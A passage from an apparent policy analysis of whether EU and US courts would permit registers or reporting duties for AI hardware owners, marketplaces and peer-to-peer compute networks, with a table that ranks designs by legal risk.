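The Court's second ruling in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, in April 2024, gives governments more latitude. It concerned a French agency that sends warnings to people who share copyrighted films and music on peer-to-peer networks. Rightsholders collect the internet addresses of file sharers, and the agency asks internet providers for the names behind them. The Court allowed this even though the offences are minor, on condition that providers keep the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody can use them to build a picture of a person's private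 life. In some cases, a court or independent body must also approve linking a name to particular files.

This case is an unusually close comparison because officials were identifying the members of a peer-to-peer network one by one. By the same reasoning, an agency that found a suspicious node could probably ask who the subscriber was. But the agency would be starting with evidence about a particular connection, and the ruling does not support collecting every member's name in advance.

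Objectors could use these precedents only by analogy, since most coordinators are not telecoms companies. In a 2022 case from Latvia, the tax authority wanted a classified advertisements website to supply details every month about people selling cars. The Court held that EU data protection law does not rule out such a duty, even one without a fixed end date, but that the authority must limit both the data and the period to what its purpose requires. Similarly, an agency could probably require regular reports from a marketplace for graphics cards but would have to justify each field in them.

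The Court's decisions also depend on who can read a register. In November 2022 it struck down an EU rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, but the authorities kept their access. A confidential register of AI hardware would therefore be much less likely to be struck down than a public one with the same entries.

### Which designs are safest?

The table ranks possible duties from the safest to the most exposed. The ratings are judgements from analogy.

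| Design | Closest cases | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator reports one total for each model | Shultz | Very likely lawful | Very likely lawful, since a total need not contain personal data |
| Companies report their own chips and sites once a year | Shultz, Corporate Transparency Act | Likely lawful | Likely lawful |
| Every owner of a large cluster registers confidentially | Corporate Transparency Act, Marchetti | Probably lawful, unless registering means admitting a crime | Probably lawful if the limit is high and the data are few |
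| Marketplace submits all hosts' names and addresses every month | Airbnb v. City of New York, the Latvian case | Doubtful | Possible, but the agency must justify each field |
| Every volunteer registers by name | Bonta, NAACP v. Alabama | Doubtful, especially for a network with a political purpose | Doubtful, because a total would often be enough |
| Officials receive continuous logs or sensor readings from homes | Chatrie, Kyllo, La Quadrature du Net | Probably unlawful without a warrant | Probably unlawful as a general measure |

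In the United States, whether courts would allow the duty depends partly on whether Congress or an agency imposes it. Since West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court has required an agency to have clear authority from Congress before taking a step of great economic or political importance. The Commerce Department based its 2024 proposal on the Defense Production Act. An agency that used that act to register hundreds of thousands of private owners would invite a challenge on this ground, even if Congress could impose the duty itself.

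A government can make the riskier designs legally safer by leaving the detailed records with the coordinator and obtaining individual entries only through demands that the coordinator can contest in court. This would meet the main objection in Patel and much of the objection in Bonta, and it resembles the individual inquiries that the EU's Court of Justice allowed in 2024. A peer-to-peer network has no coordinator to hold the records, so a government would be left with the designs that courts are most likely to reject.
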